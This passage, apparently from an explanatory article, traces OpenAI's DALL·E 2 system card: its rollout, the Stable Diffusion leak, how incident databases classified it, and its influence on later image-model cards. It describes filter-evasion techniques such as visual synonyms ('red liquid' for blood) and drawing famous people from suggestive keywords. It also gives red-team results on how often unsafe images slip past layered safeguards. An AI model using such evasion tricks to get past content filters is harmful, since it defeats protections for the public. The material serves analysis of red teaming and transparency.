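The beta also ended the ban on commercial use, including for images people had made during the Preview. Users received 50 free credits in the first month and 15 each month after, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered four images from one prompt, so bought images cost about three cents each, which would not have deterred an organised disinformation campaign.

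In August, the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that people could run on their own computers. According to Casper and colleagues, the company planned to give approved applicants the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) on 22 August, but someone leaked them a few days earlier. The model came with a safety classifier that users could switch off, and people were soon using the model to make pornography. Farid told KQED that his laboratory got a copy running in about an hour, and that OpenAI's safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore".

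Casper and colleagues hold OpenAI partly responsible. They argue that OpenAI made copies easier to fund by showing that such a model was possible, and that it published many details of its method. They report that Stability AI confirmed DALL·E 2 was a principal source of inspiration. They also criticise *Risks and Limitations* for mentioning copycats only in passing. This criticism is overstated, because the passage about other actors' investment addresses the problem directly.

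It is harder to tell how much the Preview itself changed. Casper and colleagues accept that image generators capable of offensive content were probably inevitable, but argue that a delay would have given regulation and safety research more time. OpenAI had released CLIP openly and published its work on GLIDE before DALL·E 2 appeared, so other developers already had much of what they needed to build a similar model. DALL·E 2 probably made Stable Diffusion arrive sooner, but nobody has shown how much sooner. Withholding the model while publishing the paper and the pictures would have only slightly reduced the incentive to copy it.

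OpenAI kept widening access after August. On 19 September it again allowed users to upload and edit real faces, if the people shown had consented. Gizmodo reports that the company cited better detection of misuse and requests from users, including a reconstructive surgeon who had used DALL·E to help patients visualise results. Requiring consent is sensible, but consent is much harder to check than the presence of a face. Later that month, when DALL·E had more than 1.5 million users, OpenAI removed the waitlist.

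In early November, OpenAI also gave up its claim to own the images. Until then it had licensed them to users, who could lose their rights if they broke the policy. OpenAI attributed the change to improved safety systems, but Grimm learned from customer support that it also applied to images made before those improvements. Grimm speculates that competition from Stable Diffusion played a part. Stable Diffusion's release can't explain the July beta, which came first, though OpenAI may have expected rivals by then.

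OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) announced on 3 November that outside developers could build the model into their own products. The API included OpenAI's filters for material such as hate symbols and gore. More than 3 million people were already using DALL·E and making over 4 million images a day.

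## Reception and influence on later system cards

Vox credited OpenAI for publishing the document, citing DALL·E 2 as an example of "model cards", which it counted among the good norms that AI developers had adopted voluntarily. But it objected that developers had no repeatable standards for measuring the risks they described. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Vox that the field badly needed standard metrics for bias. Without them, OpenAI's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants could show that DALL·E 2 was biased, but researchers couldn't use them to compare its bias with that of a rival or a later version.

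Technical readers who discussed the launch online were divided. One recommended the document as thorough. Another suspected that the safeguards were meant more to avoid bad press than to prevent harm, since less restricted models would cause scandals anyway. A third complained that OpenAI had recruited clever people to think up the worst uses of such a model and then published their ideas in a form that was easy to read.

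The suspicion about bad press is hard to test, because preventing harm also protects a company's reputation. The complaint about a catalogue of misuse is easier to assess and seems overstated. The park-bench example adapts the old trick of giving a real photograph a false caption, so propagandists hardly needed OpenAI to suggest it. Visual synonyms, such as ketchup for blood, are useful only for getting past a filter, and someone with an unfiltered copy of a similar model could ask for blood directly.

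### Incident 179

The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI's warnings as one of three reports of Incident 179, along with the Vox article and New Scientist's story about the words added to prompts. The entry's title mentions only gender and racial bias, although the document covers much more.

Whether a disclosed risk is an incident depends on the definition. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated" and proposes a second category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Its example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about it but had not filed them as incidents, because none yet showed that the system had misidentified a Palestinian.

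By these definitions, *Risks and Limitations* describes both incidents and issues. DALL·E 2 had already produced stereotyped pictures of flight attendants, so there was at least an event to record. The park-bench picture was an issue because nobody had yet used one like it to deceive the public. McGregor and colleagues published their proposal in November 2022, when the database held more than 300 incidents, so its editors had probably created number 179 before the "issue" category existed.

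Even the bias is a borderline case. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it is often impossible to know whether an intangible harm occurred or only could have. A stereotyped picture that only a tester saw fits that description well. They also expect "hazard", the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's term for potential harms, to replace "issue".

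Other databases have different criteria for inclusion. AIAAIC, for example, requires an event that takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). OpenAI's document would hardly qualify. According to the same paper, researchers who study these databases assume the entries reflect real harms. Anyone who counts Incident 179 would therefore need to check which of its three reports describes a real harm.

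Filing a disclosure as an incident also discourages disclosure, because a company that publishes its model's faults gets an entry it might have avoided by keeping quiet. McGregor and colleagues saw this problem and argue that, if governments start to penalise companies for hiding incidents, a category that doesn't presume an incident would encourage companies to disclose first and settle the classification later.

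Recording warnings separately from incidents also helps research. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches AI incidents with the company filings in force on the day of each incident to check whether the company had warned investors about that type of risk. The same test would not be fair for Incident 179, because OpenAI's warning is part of the evidence for the incident.

### Where the idea came from

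Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* introduced a prototype system card on 23 February 2022, six weeks before OpenAI launched DALL·E 2. The prototype covered the system that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. Meta went beyond model cards because it used similar image classifiers for different purposes, such as flagging harmful posts and recommending posts.

In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, the technical paper behind the prototype, Procope, Cheema and colleagues drew on older sources: model cards, datasheets (which document training data) and IBM's FactSheets (which resemble a supplier's declaration that a product meets its specifications). Their system card starts with a diagram of the system's components and links to a model card for each model. It then follows an example input through the system, and readers can change the input to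 see how the result changes.

Like Meta's card, OpenAI's document has a broad scope, but it describes how a system could fail or be misused, while Meta wanted to explain how a system normally works. OpenAI may have taken the name "system card" from Meta, since it created its repository five weeks after Meta's announcement, but it based little of the content on Meta's design.

Meta also anticipated two problems that affected OpenAI's document: cards can go out of date, and too much detail could help attackers. It suggested time stamps as a partial remedy for the first. Procope and colleagues proposed giving different readers different levels of information. This would have addressed the complaint about a catalogue of misuse, but it would also have hidden the findings from the public.

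### Evidence of influence

Citations are the most direct evidence that the document influenced later cards. In the 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI named the original paper on model cards, Meta's announcement of system cards and the DALL·E 2 document as inspirations. It also cited the DALL·E 2 document as an example of using outside expertise to test a model in particular fields. The DALL·E 3 card, from October 2023, credits the same three works. In that card, OpenAI also cited the document when describing DALL·E 3's training-data filters as an extension of DALL·E 2's, and wrote that its earlier red teaming had informed the new tests.

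The DALL·E 3 card also develops the 2022 document's idea of visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood. Testers found that early versions of DALL·E 3 were still vulnerable to them. They then found that the model would similarly draw famous people from suggestive keywords, without their names.

People who took part give a second kind of evidence. Ahmad and colleagues date OpenAI's external red teaming from DALL·E 2 and put that launch first in a list of six for which the company disclosed red-team details in system cards. Brundage wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the teams he led had started the red-teaming programme and driven "the first several OpenAI system cards". Ahmad, Ahmad's co-author Mishkin, and Brundage were three of the document's five authors, so they were well placed to know but also had an interest in its reputation. Their accounts also concern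 the testing programme more than the text, and OpenAI could have continued the programme without publishing anything.

Resemblance is much weaker evidence of influence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks on prompts and uploaded pictures, which DALL·E 2 also had, but any company that runs a public image generator would probably check both. The card doesn't cite the 2022 document, and it traces its image-safety classifiers to the launch of GPT-4o's image generator.

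All of this evidence comes from OpenAI. It supports the claim that the document was a model for the company's own 2023 system cards, but it doesn't show that other developers followed it.

### What later cards could measure

| | DALL·E 2 (April 2022) | DALL·E 3 (October 2023) | Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Images 2.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Explicit content, bias, harassment, disinformation | Sexual content, bias, body image, disinformation, public figures, weapons, copyright | Policy violations, deepfakes, biological and chemical weapons | Policy violations, deepfakes, biological and cyber risks |
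| Evidence | Sample images and examples of misuse | Rates from a user trial and internal tests | Detection rates for each layer of safeguards | Results for nine policy categories, with significance tests |
| Testers | 23 outside researchers, according to Vox | 16 named people | One unnamed bioweapons expert | No outside testers described |
| Safeguards | Training-data filters, input filters, monitoring, limited access | Training-data filters, prompt rewriting, blocklists, output classifiers | Prompt classifiers, a reasoning model that checks inputs and outputs, a watermark | Similar checks, plus Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark |

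The DALL·E 3 system card reports an analysis of more than 100,000 requests from an early trial, which found that about 3,500 images, or just under 2.6%, contained public figures. OpenAI had no comparable record of how outsiders used DALL·E 2 when it published the earlier document in April 2022, because the Preview was only beginning.

OpenAI then used the finding to improve its safeguards. It wrote 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures, and 2.5% of the early version's images contained one. With the new safeguards, none did, though zero in 500 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%. OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from the trial that it considered likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% did so, and the safeguards refused 63%.

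The card also describes how OpenAI improved its detector for sexual images. The early detector often missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To train a better one, OpenAI pasted sexual images over a fifth of the area of harmless pictures. It also pasted harmless patches into other pictures, so that the detector couldn't succeed just by spotting the edges of a patch. The original detector caught one of 64 difficult images, and after this and several other changes, it caught 50.

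By 2026, OpenAI could measure each layer of its safeguards separately. For Images 2.0, it ran 3,112 prompts designed to provoke violations, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. The prompt check caught 529 of them, or 77%. A system that checked only the words would have missed the other 156, which is the weakness that visual synonyms exploit. The image check caught 129 of these, leaving 27 that would have reached the user.

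The percentage of violations caught can be misleading by itself. In "thinking" mode, where the system reasons before it draws, the two checks together caught 87.5% of violating images, compared with 96.1% in the ordinary mode. But thinking mode produced far fewer violating images, so those that got past the checks made up about the same share of all images, 0.8% compared with 0.9%. Both results exclude any violations the automated grader failed to recognise.

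For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported that 1.09% of its test prompts got an unsafe image past the safeguards of one new model, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. It added that no such difference was statistically significant. Some prompt categories were also very small. The extremism percentages, for example, are consistent with a set of just 39 prompts, one of which got an unsafe image past Images 2.0's safeguards.

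The April and September cards report different failure rates for Images 2.0, 0.9% and 1.64%, so the result depends heavily on the test. OpenAI avoided a false comparison by retesting the old system alongside the new ones. This partly addresses Vox's complaint about standards, but it only helps compare systems from the same company.

The later cards also cover the risk that generated images could help people make weapons or other dangerous substances, which grew as the models improved. DALL·E 3's testers asked for diagrams of chemical weapons and found them too inaccurate to be much use. For Images 2.0, an expert judged that a few pictures were accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances, and OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability. For Images 2.5, it adapted tests written for language models by having the image model draw its reasoning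 and answer inside a picture. Neither new model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold, but the company kept the safeguards.

OpenAI wrote in the DALL·E 3 system card that it had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse of DALL·E 2 for disinformation over the previous year. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI would probably have missed a deception like the park-bench example in the DALL·E 2 document, in which a harmless image of happy people on a bench is shared to contradict reports of a military operation in the park.

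### What the newer cards leave out

The two 2026 cards measure how well safeguards work better than the 2022 document does, but they cover less. Neither has a section on bias, which OpenAI discussed at length in the DALL·E 3 card, including narrow ideals of beauty and a tendency to show blind and deaf people with their eyes or ears covered.

This omission matters because OpenAI's earlier findings on bias conflict. In 2023 it wrote that DALL·E 3 tended by default to show people who were White, female and young, but its 2025 tests found that the same model's images of individuals showed mostly men. Readers of the two cards can't tell whether the model showed more women or more men in ordinary use. A fixed test repeated in every card, of the kind Ngo wanted, would have made this much clearer.

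The newer cards also include less information about who tested the models. The 2026 cards describe no external red team, though OpenAI may still have used one. The published evidence comes mainly from automated tests, which are easy to repeat but poorly suited to finding new kinds of failure. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the testers' backgrounds, which model versions they used, what they tested and which examples influenced decisions.

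The drawbacks of the safeguards have also become harder to see. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that model cards never discuss trade-offs such as accuracy against fairness, even though ethical guidelines often do. OpenAI did discuss a trade-off in 2022, when it disclosed that filtering sexual images had reduced the number of women in DALL·E 2's pictures. In 2023 it reported that its detector for sexual images wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless images in one test. The 2026 cards don't report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, so a filter that blocked far too many of them could still score very well.

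Researchers disagree about what else a card should contain. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues for system cards because organisations that build a model into their own products need to know its risks in that setting. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) objects that existing cards describe a system only as a whole and lack a machine-readable account of how it reasons about a particular concept. Such an account would be a large addition, and it seems less urgent for an image generator than restoring the figures on bias and false alarms.

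Prospective readers interviewed for *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) had simpler requests. A compliance expert wanted to know a system's risk level and how it was determined. A member of the public wanted to know how safe the product was "and who certified it". The Images 2.0 card meets the expert's request on biological risk, because OpenAI explains why it treated the model as highly capable.

The second request is harder for a company to meet alone. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Brundage said that no one forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that the companies "kind of write their own rules". Fortune added that the public has to trust what they report about their own tests. Neither of the 2026 cards names an outside auditor.
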